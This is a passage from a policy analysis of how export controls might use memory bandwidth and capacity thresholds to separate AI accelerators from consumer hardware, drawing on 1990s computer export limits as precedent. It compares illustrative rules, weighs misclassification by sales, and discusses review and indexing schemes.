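| Memory bandwidth cut to about 2,000 GB/s | prompt processing | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth cut to 1,500 GB/s | prompt processing | 32% |
| Cores cut from 132 to 108 | text generation | 2% |
| Cores cut by half | text generation | 22% |

These results count against any rule that applies a memory threshold only to chips with a high TPP. Halving the H100's cores would cut its TPP from about 15,800 to about 7,900 but make text generation only 22 percent slower. The H20 has a TPP of only around 2,400, yet Somala reports that it takes 25 percent less time between tokens than the H100 when serving few users. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that text generation needs little computing power and a great deal of memory, and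 that mainstream processors have the opposite balance. Chips designed for those needs would have a low TPP.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a chip for prompt processing that uses GDDR7, though nobody has built it. They assume sixteen 4 GB packages on a 512-bit bus at 32 Gb/s, which gives 64 GB of memory and 2,048 GB/s of bandwidth. In simulation, it processes prompts 8 percent faster than the H100, at 52 percent lower cost for chip and memory, and generates text at 80 percent of the H100's speed. With 2 GB packages, it would hold only 32 GB, the same as an RTX 5090, but eight such chips could still hold BLOOM at one byte per weight. A rule that required both high bandwidth and high capacity would then not cover it, though its TPP of about 30,700 would be far over the existing limit.

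### Limits on a chip's architecture

Ning and Wentzlaff prefer to start from features that AI depends on and games do not. They show how limits on these features could replace the test of whether a chip is marketed for data centers, and how a rule could allow gaming chips whose design restricts their AI performance.

A rule could plausibly limit the ratio of matrix arithmetic to general-purpose arithmetic. AI chips do most of their work in blocks that multiply matrices, while games rely more on general-purpose units. The prompt-processing chip in *SPAD* has half the general-purpose arithmetic of an H100 and nearly twice the matrix arithmetic, and it is faster. An H100 does about 15 times as much 16-bit matrix arithmetic as general-purpose arithmetic, according to the figures Zhang and colleagues use. The ratio for the RTX 5090 is about 4, since its TPP of 6,704 corresponds to 419 trillion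 16-bit operations a second and its general-purpose units manage about 105 trillion. A limit between 4 and 15 would separate the two chips without requiring games to run slower.

A limit on architecture can distinguish gaming processors from data-center processors, but it would not separate the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000, because they share a processor design. Much of the hardware with GDDR7 pairs a gaming processor with more memory, so a rule that covers those cards still needs a limit on memory capacity.

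Ning and Wentzlaff also found that architectural constraints can make a chip's performance easier to predict. Chips with equal theoretical computing power can differ widely in how fast they run a language model, so it is hard for a regulator to know what performance a TPP limit allows. Adding architectural constraints to the limit narrowed the spread of performance by a factor of up to 42.4. For example, if designs that passed a TPP limit alone took between 100 and 524 milliseconds over a task, the largest reduction would leave a range 10 milliseconds wide. A narrower spread helps a regulator predict how good a chip just under the limit can be at AI, but the regulator still has to find out which consumer products lie above it.

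Architectural rules also depend on assumptions about what designers can build, which go out of date. Zhang and colleagues ruled out LPDDR for their chip because it provides too little bandwidth per millimeter of the processor's edge. In 2025 they estimated 8 GB/s per millimeter for LPDDR5X in Apple's M4, 22 for GDDR7 in the RTX 5090 and 68 for HBM3. At 8 GB/s per millimeter, the D270's processor would need about 190 millimeters of edge, but the largest chip that factories normally print in one piece has a perimeter of about 118 millimeters. Intel evidently found a denser arrangement. Regulators who based a rule on the 2025 estimate would have treated a card like the D270 as impossible.

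### Three rules and ten products

The three rules below are invented for illustration, and no government has proposed them. Each requires all of its conditions.

- The part rule covers loose memory packages that run at 9.6 Gb/s or more and hold at least 3 GB.
- The card rule covers finished products with more than 1,000 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth and more than 40 GB of memory.
- The third rule adds a TPP of at least 4,800 to the card rule.

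The table applies these rules to the ten products compared at the start. For the part rule, "covered" means the rule restricts the product's memory when that memory is sold separately.

| Product | Part rule | Card rule | Card rule with TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI hardware** | | | |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | covered | covered | covered |
| Nvidia RTX 6000D | covered | covered | **missed** |
| Intel GPU D270 | covered | covered | probably covered |
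| Qualcomm AI200 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Moore Threads MTT S4000 | **missed** | **missed** | **missed** |
| **Consumer hardware** | | | |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | spared | spared | spared |
| Gaming laptop with RTX 5090 Laptop | **covered** | spared | spared |
| Phone with Snapdragon 8 Elite | **covered** | spared | spared |
| PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | spared | spared | spared |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | spared | spared | spared |
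| **Consumer products covered** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **AI products missed** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two entries in the last column are inferred. Nvidia sold the RTX 6000D in China without a license, which implies a TPP under 4,800. Killian reports that the D270 can perform 1.3 quadrillion operations a second. If those are 4-bit operations, its TPP is 5,200, and wider operations would make it higher. But if Intel doubles its figure to account for operations the chip can skip, as Nvidia does, the 4-bit TPP would be only 2,600.

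The card rule does best. It already spares every consumer product among the ten, so adding a TPP condition would only exempt the RTX 6000D. A TPP condition could be useful for server processors, however. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need at least a notification before export to China, because designers had been improving their AI performance. The card rule would similarly cover Nvidia's Vera, a general-purpose server processor, because it has 1,200 GB/s of bandwidth and far more than 40 GB of memory. A drafter who wanted to spare Vera could add a TPP condition with a threshold well below 4,800, or exempt such processors by name.

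If the card rule used "or" instead of "and", it would cover anything above 1,000 GB/s or above 40 GB. That would cover all five AI products, including the AI200, whose 768 GB would be enough without a bandwidth figure. But it would also cover consumer devices, including the RTX 5090 for its bandwidth and the larger-memory versions of the AMD computer and the Mac Studio for their capacity.

The card rule's score is somewhat inflated because the two limits were chosen with these ten products in view. Products that played no part in the choice are a fairer test. The rule covers the RTX PRO 5500 and the 48 GB RTX PRO 5000, but not the RTX 5080, the RTX 5090D v2, Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra or AMD's 192 GB computers. It would also cover Rubin CPX, a shelved Nvidia design with 128 GB of memory and, according to SemiAnalysis, 2.0 TB/s of bandwidth. It misses Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo, which has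 plenty of memory but only 408 GB/s of bandwidth. The rule therefore sorts products on sale today rather well, apart from slow AI cards, but some margins are narrow. A Mac Studio with a quarter more bandwidth than the M3 Ultra model would exceed both limits.

Designers would try to stay under whichever limit was easier to meet. Intel could leave seven of the D270's twenty memory packages off the board, which would reduce its bandwidth to 998 GB/s. With 24 GB packages the card would still hold 312 GB, but it would generate text for one user about 35 percent more slowly. A limit of 1,400 GB/s would slow the same card by only 10 percent, but some buyers would accept the larger loss. A maker that cared more about bandwidth could keep the memory at 40 GB and raise the bandwidth as much as it liked. Makers could also put two processors on one board so that each stays under the limit. According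 to CSET, the US chip controls have added up the figures for all the chips on a circuit board since 2022, and a memory clause could do the same.

### Errors weighed by sales

Counting products gives a phone the same weight as a Mac Studio with 512 GB. In a normal year, makers sell more than a billion phones, roughly 250 million PCs and tens of millions of gaming cards. Measured by units sold, the part rule's error on phones is larger than all the other errors in the table combined.

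Suppose 300 million phones a year each contain one memory package fast enough for the part rule to cover. The 2 million packages needed for 100,000 D270 cards would be less than 1 percent of the total, so the rule would restrict about 150 phone packages for every package it was meant to stop. At a million cards, the share would still be only about 6 percent.

The AI share looks larger in gigabytes than in packages. A server with 2 TB of LPDDR5X beside its main processors has as much memory as 128 phones with 16 GB each, in only 32 packages. The number of gigabytes determines how much silicon goes to each market, so it matters more to a memory maker allocating factory output than to a customs officer counting reels of packages.

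GDDR7 has a smaller consumer market than LPDDR5X, so AI can account for a larger share of demand. If gaming cards and laptops use 240 million packages a year (30 million products with eight each), the 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered would need another 84 million, or about a quarter of the combined total. If Nvidia filled only a tenth of those orders, as expected, the share would be about 3 percent. The share for all AI and professional cards could lie outside that range because China is only one market, but a rule on GDDR7 would still cover far fewer consumer devices than one on LPDDR5X.

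The AI hardware that a rule misses also needs to be weighed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January 2026 policy could allow up to one million H200-class chips into China. By comparison, 100,000 uncontrolled D270 cards would be a modest leak. They would have the memory bandwidth of about 32,000 H200s, although their 16 million gigabytes of capacity would match about 113,000. A strict rule on LPDDR5X cards would therefore do little for a government that licenses hundreds of thousands of H200s, but more for one that refuses all HBM-based chips.

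None of this includes the AI work that people do on consumer cards. According to the Russian analyst firm TAdviser, cited by Tom's Hardware, the most popular AI accelerator in Russia in 2025 was the RTX 4060, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory. TAdviser's category may include cards bought for other work. Even so, both card rules exempt the RTX 4060 by a wide margin, and any rule that covered it would cover most of the gaming market.

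### Denial, licensing and reporting

The harm from mistakenly covering a consumer product depends on whether the rule denies exports or licenses them. Under a policy of denial, the maker loses the whole sale and the buyer can't get the product. Under licensing, they face delay, paperwork and any conditions the government attaches, which are heavy for the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that the required laboratory test brings each chip through the United States on its way from Taiwan to China, which lets the US government collect a 25 percent tariff. On an RTX 5090D v2 at its list price of $2,299, a tariff of that size would come to about $575, before the cost of the detour. The institute doubts that such controls will achieve much unless someone can audit them once the chips are in China.

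A reporting requirement does the least harm if the rule is wrong, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. The United States tried one with a joint threshold in a 2023 executive order, which required reports on computing clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the order proof that governments can run such a scheme, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete. At Killian's figure for the D270's speed, reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 77,000 cards, so the computing half of the test would have excluded all but enormous installations.

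With a lower threshold, there could be too many reports to read. If one PC in twenty has more than 40 GB of memory, the "or" version of the card rule would cover over 12 million PCs a year. An authority would have to check a random sample. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar case, the inspection of finished chips for tampering. If inspectors examine one chip in a thousand at random, the chance that they find at least one of 1,000 bad chips is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The same chance applies to reports only if the diverted goods are spread over 1,000 of them. A smuggler who put everything into one large shipment would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being checked, so the authority should check large shipments far more often than small ones.

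The rule that covers the most products can therefore carry the mildest requirement. A government could ask for reports on bulk shipments of anything above 1,000 GB/s or above 40 GB, require a license only for products above both limits, and reserve denial for particular buyers. Sellers would report a pallet of RTX 5090s but not a single card sold in a shop. The exact licensing limits would also matter somewhat less, because bulk shipments of products just under them would still show up in reports.

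*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes computing power as the trigger. It keeps memory and interconnect bandwidth for secondary checks because it considers them too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. That order makes sense for the paper's aim of halting very large training runs, but it would be a mistake for cards built to run finished models, because a chip with plenty of memory and a low TPP would avoid the trigger and its memory would never be checked.

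### A limit per buyer

Consumer and AI purchases differ most in size. A gamer buys one card and a data center buys thousands, so a rule could exempt small purchases of any hardware. BIS has considered a similar approach for AI chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, based on press reports from March 2026, describes a draft framework that sorted buyers by how much computing power they wanted. The lowest tier was for purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors or the equivalent. BIS withdrew the draft before issuing it.

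The number of smaller cards that count as "the equivalent" of 1,000 GB300 processors depends heavily on whether the rule counts TPP, memory bandwidth or memory capacity. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, 8,000 GB/s of bandwidth and 288 GB of memory. The first row of the table assumes a TPP of 5,200 for the D270.

| Measure | Intel D270, 160 GB | Intel D270, 480 GB | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (TPP) | 11,500 | 11,500 | 8,900 |
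| Total DRAM bandwidth | 5,200 | 5,200 | 4,500 |
| Memory capacity | 1,800 | 600 | 9,000 |

A limit on computing power would let a buyer purchase nineteen times as many of the larger Intel cards as a limit on capacity. For the RTX 5090, the choice of measure changes the number allowed by only a factor of two. To keep the limit effective for cards with LPDDR5X, a drafter could count each purchase by all three measures and apply whichever allows the fewest cards.

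Buyers can also split their purchases. Ansari notes that a cloud customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several, and a company can do the same with card dealers or subsidiaries. He describes a proposal for cloud providers to keep a running total for each customer and raise a warning at set fractions of the limit. For hardware, sellers would have to pool their totals, and someone would have to establish who owns each buyer. That is feasible for a few hundred server customers, but for gaming cards it would require a register of ordinary shoppers unless the rule applied only above, say, fifty cards.

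Treaty proposals mostly do not settle this question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says an agreement must specify which types of chip it tracks, and puts consumer graphics cards outside its scope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts the US criteria for AI chips and warns that verification would face major problems if people could pool gaming cards for a large training run, as cryptocurrency miners do. Like Aarne and Petrie, it expects a large pool to be discovered, and records of bulk purchases would help with detection.

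Loose memory does not suit a limit per buyer at all, because phone makers order packages by the million.

Even for finished cards, a purchase limit restricts scale more than access. Three of the 480 GB D270 cards can hold the weights of Kimi K2, and any limit loose enough for a small engineering firm would allow three. With those, the buyer could serve a handful of people. Serving millions would take thousands of cards, and sellers can be required to report orders of that size.

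## How consumer hardware overtakes fixed thresholds

The cutoffs compared so far fit products on sale in 2026, but consumer hardware keeps improving. The United States had the same problem in the 1990s, when it required export licenses for computers above a fixed speed. Within ten years it had raised that speed almost a thousandfold.

### US limits on computers from 1992 to 2002

The limit was measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a forerunner of TPP. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limit's history.

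| Year | License limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 the figures apply to civilian buyers in "Tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia and India. Military buyers there had a lower limit until 2000. *Export Controls* (2002), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counts seven revisions since 1993. On average the limit doubled about once a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

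The government raised the limits because of what was on the market. In July 1999, the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) declared computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because so many were about to go on sale. The national security agencies had found no definite level of computing power at which a computer became militarily useful, so they had no other natural place to set the limit.

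Parts sold separately from computers had their own limit, as they might under a memory rule. The White House raised the limit for general-purpose processors from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS, although US companies planned to sell chips above 2,000 MTOPS within months. Harold Johnson of GAO explained in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) that, as a result, civilian buyers in China and Russia could by then import processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a license, along with most other parts for machines with four or eight processors, and assemble the computers themselves.

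Buyers could also link many uncontrolled computers together, which is why GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective. The Defense Department disagreed in part, concluding in 2001 that a cluster was no substitute for a single powerful machine.

### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and other professionals, at the end of August 1999. In October, Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the G4 was missing from Apple's product launch in Hong Kong and that Apple expected no clearance before late January. According to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*, Steve Jobs boasted that the government classified the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries.

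TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. It is a weak source because it gets the size of the July 1999 increase wrong, but a rating between 2,000 and 6,500 fits the other evidence. A civilian buyer in China needed no license for a machine in that range. However, a defense law for fiscal year 1998 required the exporter to notify the government before each sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, gave officials ten days to object, and required a check on the computer after delivery. A company can meet these requirements for a few large servers but hardly for a computer sold in shops.

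Two months before the G4 came out, President Clinton had decided to raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS. The same law delayed the change until 180 days after he reported to Congress. He sent the report on July 26, so the delay lasted until late January 2000. That matches an Associated Press story in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), which says Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January. The Information Technology Industry Council (2000), a trade association, told a senator that the delay had also kept an IBM personal computer out of some markets.

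Congress soon accepted the industry's complaint. The Senate voted 86 to 11 to cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60, according to HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000), and the change became law that October. But the inspections remained a burden, and in January 2002 the Commerce Department still had about 700 to carry out, some on computers that had since become too ordinary to control.

### The PlayStation 2

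Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 in March 2000, the month it went on sale. The ministry's original reason was encryption, according to Hong (2000), and in April it added the concern that parts of the console could be used in weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* cites Japanese press reports that the console processed images quickly enough to resemble a missile guidance system. Widescreen Review reports that the controls also covered the console's eight-megabyte memory card.

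An export worth $472 or more required a license, and a console cost $376. A traveler could take one abroad without a license, but taking two without one could bring five years in prison. Sony expected to get its permit and described the controls as extra paperwork. Widescreen Review reported that by April 18 the ministry was simplifying the procedure, and that the minister called the console "after all, a general-purpose product".

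The episode is weaker evidence than the G4 because Sony had not yet begun selling the console in Europe or the United States, and the controls do not seem to have delayed its plans. They do show a problem with exempting small purchases. Japan's exemption allowed only one console, and it would not have allowed even one if the model had been more expensive, though a single console would have been no more dangerous.

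### Replacing the measure or dropping the control

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic. MTOPS also counted the short calculations that cheap processors do for video and sound, which could make an ordinary computer look up to twice as good at scientific work as it was. The new measure multiplies that count of 64-bit operations by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for non-vector processors. The new limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second therefore allowed 2.5 trillion unweighted operations on non-vector processors and about 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

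BIS had also considered suggestions to include memory bandwidth, but the alternatives were either hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Its 2026 definition of total DRAM bandwidth suggests that the definitional problem could be solved.

The better formula separated special-purpose supercomputers from ordinary machines more clearly, but its limit also became outdated. Governments agreed to raise it in December 2009, and the US did so in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

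In June 1990 CoCom, the Western export control group of the Cold War, agreed to delete 30 items from its industrial list and replace the rest with a shorter "core list" (Hansard (1990)). The deleted items included semiconductor diodes and transistors, according to Tech Monitor. This is a precedent for dropping controls on common components, but it does not show how long a limit on the capacity or access time of DRAM chips would have lasted.

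### How fast consumer memory improves

Memory improves more slowly than computers did in the 1990s. Each row of the table compares two products about ten years apart, using the makers' published specifications. The doubling times are calculated from those two products.

| Product | Then | Now | Bandwidth doubles every | Capacity doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Nvidia gaming card | GTX 980 Ti (2015): 336 GB/s, 6 GB | RTX 5090 (2025): 1,792 GB/s, 32 GB | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
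| Mid-range Nvidia gaming card | GTX 970 (2014): 224 GB/s, 4 GB | RTX 5070 (2025): 672 GB/s, 12 GB | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Top gaming laptop | GTX 980M (2014): 160 GB/s, 8 GB | RTX 5090 Laptop (2025): 896 GB/s, 24 GB | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| Flagship phone | Snapdragon 810 (2015): 26 GB/s, 4 GB | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 (2025): 85 GB/s, 16 GB | about 6 years | about 5 years |
| Apple MacBook Pro | 2015 model: 26 GB/s, 16 GB | M4 Max (2024): 546 GB/s, 128 GB | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |

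The MacBook Pro is the exception because Apple made its memory bus four times as wide in 2021. Faster memory accounts for about a fivefold increase in bandwidth, and the wider bus accounts for the rest. A forecast based on earlier laptops would not have included the wider bus.

A trend estimated from only two products is unreliable. Starting with the GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 instead of the GTX 980 Ti gives doubling times of 4.2 years for bandwidth and 5.1 years for capacity. Growth is also uneven. The RTX 4090 had only 8 percent more bandwidth than the RTX 3090 of two years earlier, and then the switch to GDDR7 gave the RTX 5090 78 percent more than the RTX 4090.

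Del Sozzo and colleagues found slightly faster growth in Nvidia's data-center processors, whose memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, memory grows about eightfold in a decade on data-center processors and nearly sixfold on top gaming cards. The gap is therefore widening slowly, which helps a government only if it keeps raising its threshold.

### When consumer products would cross a 40 GB limit

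The card rule in the comparison of combined rules covered products with more than 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth and more than 40 GB of memory. Top gaming cards have been above the first figure since the RTX 4090 in 2022, so only the capacity limit exempts them. The years until a trend crosses a limit are:

years = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ current capacity)

For the RTX 5090's 32 GB, this gives 4.0 × log₂(40 ÷ 32), or 1.3 years after January 2025, so the top gaming card should have crossed the limit in spring 2026. It did not, because memory prices have delayed new gaming cards and Nvidia has not replaced the RTX 5090.

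If the next top card keeps the RTX 5090's layout but uses the 3 GB packages now available, it would have 48 GB and exceed the limit. The last four top cards came out 24 to 27 months apart, so the next would be due in early 2027, though expensive memory could easily delay it until 2028. In either case, the card rule would cover a gaming card within about two years.

A higher limit would last longer but cover less. The next table gives the year the trend for top gaming cards reaches each limit, for two doubling times.

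| Capacity limit | Doubling every 4 years | Doubling every 5 years | Current cards at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB | 2026 | 2026 | none |
| 64 GB | 2029 | 2030 | none |
| 84 GB | 2030 | 2032 | RTX 6000D, RTX PRO 5500 |
| 96 GB | 2031 | 2033 | RTX PRO 6000 |

Most gamers would not notice an outdated threshold for many years. At the mid-range growth rate, the successors of the RTX 5070 would pass 1,000 GB/s around the end of 2028 but would not pass 40 GB until about 2036. The threshold would at first affect a small number of expensive cards. A government might accept that for a while, especially if it granted licenses for those cards instead of denying them.

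A desktop computer may already have crossed both limits. The 2025 Mac Studio stayed under the card rule because its M3 Ultra chip had 819 GB/s of bandwidth. Apple's newer M5 chips use memory running at 9.6 Gb/s per connection. If the M5 Ultra keeps the same 1,024-bit bus, it has about 1,229 GB/s of bandwidth, with up to 512 GB of memory, and a rule fitted to exclude the 2025 model would cover it.

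### Consumer memory that could count as HBM

The US definition of HBM could also apply to consumer parts, because it covers any DRAM with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. The table applies that test to announced and recent memory and marks any area that is an assumption.

| Memory | Form | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 at 42.5 Gb/s | package | 170 | 168 | 1.0 |
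| LPDDR6 at 10.7 Gb/s | phone package | 114 | 174 (assumed) | 0.65 |
| LPDDR6 at 14.4 Gb/s | phone package | 154 | 174 (assumed) | 0.88 |
| LPDDR6 at 14.4 Gb/s | bare stack of four dies | 154 | 67 (assumed) | 2.3 |
| Samsung wide-connection DRAM | package | over 200 | 100 (assumed) | over 2.0 |
| Memory for Apple's R1 headset chip | bare die | 256 | 50 (assumed) | 5.1 |

GDDR7 and LPDDR6 in ordinary packages stay well below the limit of 2 GB/s per square millimeter. The LPDDR6 standard allows up to 14.4 Gb/s, and a phone package with 96 connections would need more than twice that speed to reach the limit.

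An unpackaged stack of four LPDDR6 dies at the top speed exceeds the limit if it covers less than 77 square millimeters. The 67 in the table is the area of the 16 Gb CXMT die that TechInsights measured. Covering unpackaged stacks would probably cause little trouble, because makers usually ship dies as whole wafers and stack them at the packaging plant, and one such die with its own 24 connections has a density of only about 0.6.

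Memory with a much wider connection is a more serious case. Samsung said in early 2025 that it was developing a low-power version for phones, with more than 200 GB/s of bandwidth and a launch planned for 2028. It would fall below the limit in a package as large as today's but exceed it in one measuring 10 by 10 millimeters. Designers have a reason to keep the package small, because shorter wires use less power. If they do, exporting memory for a flagship phone to China, where many phones are assembled, could require a US license. The 2024 limit would then start to cover consumer products about four years after it was introduced.

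Apple's Vision Pro headset may have contained memory above the BIS limit on bandwidth density even before BIS wrote the definition. Apple gives the memory bandwidth of the headset's R1 chip as 256 GB/s, and press reports described a custom one-gigabit (0.125 GB) DRAM from SK hynix. Even if the memory die measured 50 square millimeters, a generous estimate, its bandwidth density would be more than twice the limit. The control would not cover the finished R1 because its memory shares a package with the processor, but the memory die alone could need a license if BIS treats it as a stack.

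An eighth of a gigabyte is too little memory to hold a large language model. BIS could exempt parts this small by adding a minimum capacity of 1 GB per part, and the control would still cover every standard HBM stack. The minimum would not exempt a phone's main memory, which holds far more than 1 GB.

### Scheduled reviews

The simplest remedy is to review the limit at fixed intervals, as the White House promised in 1999 to do every six months. Officials can consider military uses, smuggling and the state of the market at each review, and somebody is responsible for the result.

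Officials tend to raise thresholds late or rely on forecasts. When the U.S. government announced new limits in February 2000, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports called them a "short-term fix" in *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal*. The new limits let exporters ship computers of up to 12,500 MTOPS to China without a license, but the coalition calculated that a business server with four of Intel's upcoming Itanium processors would reach 23,731 MTOPS. The government raised the limits again six months later.

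It then made the opposite mistake and raised the limit too early. The administration justified the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies expected to make them and found that only one, Unisys, was doing so. The forecast had come from the industry that wanted the higher limit. Johnson had already warned the Senate that officials were relaxing controls based on anticipated rather than actual sales.

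Memory would be easier to keep up with. If the best consumer product doubles every four years, it gains about 9 percent during a 180-day delay, compared with 41 percent if it doubles every year. An annual review with a 20 percent margin would cover average growth, but it would not have covered the jump from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. A review should therefore also follow the announcement of a new memory generation or a new top gaming card.

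### Limits indexed to the best consumer product

A government could avoid forecasts by setting the limit at, for example, 1.25 times the memory capacity of the best gaming card on sale. The limit would now be 40 GB, and it would rise to 60 GB when a 48 GB card came out. In 1999 the White House wanted something similar for computers, with controls that recognized the "practical impossibility" of restricting goods sold by the hundreds of thousands. The Defense Department rejected automatic indexing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*.

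The department's objection was reasonable, because a product's popularity with consumers is a poor guide to its danger. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that tracked nuclear exports, told the Senate that a proposed exemption for mass-market goods would also exempt the precision switches used in nuclear weapons and the carbon fibers used in rockets. Dan Hoydysh of the computer industry coalition replied that the president could override any exemption. An index based only on the memory capacity of gaming cards would avoid most of Milhollin's examples, but it would still release AI hardware from control over time. If the threshold were 1.25 times the capacity of the best gaming card, the rule would stop covering the RTX PRO 6000 once gaming cards reached 77 GB, in about 2030.

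Companies could also manipulate the index. Nvidia sells both gaming cards and AI cards, so it could raise the limit for AI cards by launching an expensive gaming card with 96 GB. For LPDDR5X, the 512 GB Mac Studio would set the limit by itself, and every version of Intel's D270 would fall below it. The rule would therefore have to count only products that sell in large numbers to consumers, perhaps a million a year. Johnson complained in 2000 that the government had never defined "widely available", and an index cannot work without such a definition. Makers rarely publish sales by model, so they would have to report those figures to the government.

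### Limits based on what the target country can make

The third method sets the limit just above what the target country can produce or buy elsewhere, because restricting anything below that level loses exporters sales and adds little security. BIS partly followed this reasoning in 2006, when it considered what Tier 3 countries could achieve and cited Chinese clusters on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers.

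A rival's ability is difficult to measure. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document how they had chosen the 0.75 threshold, and that the Top500 list relied on self-reported data. The new threshold freed from licensing 28 of 29 computers that the government had previously licensed only with extensive conditions. Commerce and Defense replied that they had checked the list against tests of comparable US systems, but did not tell GAO how many machines they had compared.

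CXMT advertises LPDDR5X memory at 10.7 Gb/s, but that doesn't show how much of it the company can make or how reliable it is. Under US rules, a foreign product counts as available only if its quality is comparable and there is enough of it to make a control ineffective. A country could also raise the threshold by exaggerating its production, or accidentally keep it low by hiding its best products.

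Even a perfect measurement of China's ability to supply itself might not protect consumers. If China can make enough LPDDR5X at 10.7 Gb/s for its own needs, the LPDDR limit would be above that speed, and memory for Intel's D270 and most phones could be exported freely. But if China could not make a type of memory in quantity, the limit would be below every current product, including gaming cards. A government can use this method to identify which controls would be effective, and an index to identify which would disrupt ordinary buyers.

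A drafter could set the limit at whichever figure is higher and let it rise automatically unless the Defense Department objects within 60 days. At the Senate hearing, Robert Lieberman, the department's assistant inspector general for auditing, made a related demand that no item leave the control list without the department's agreement unless the president decides otherwise. With a deadline, the department could stop a dangerous increase but could not hold up the next Power Mac by replying late.
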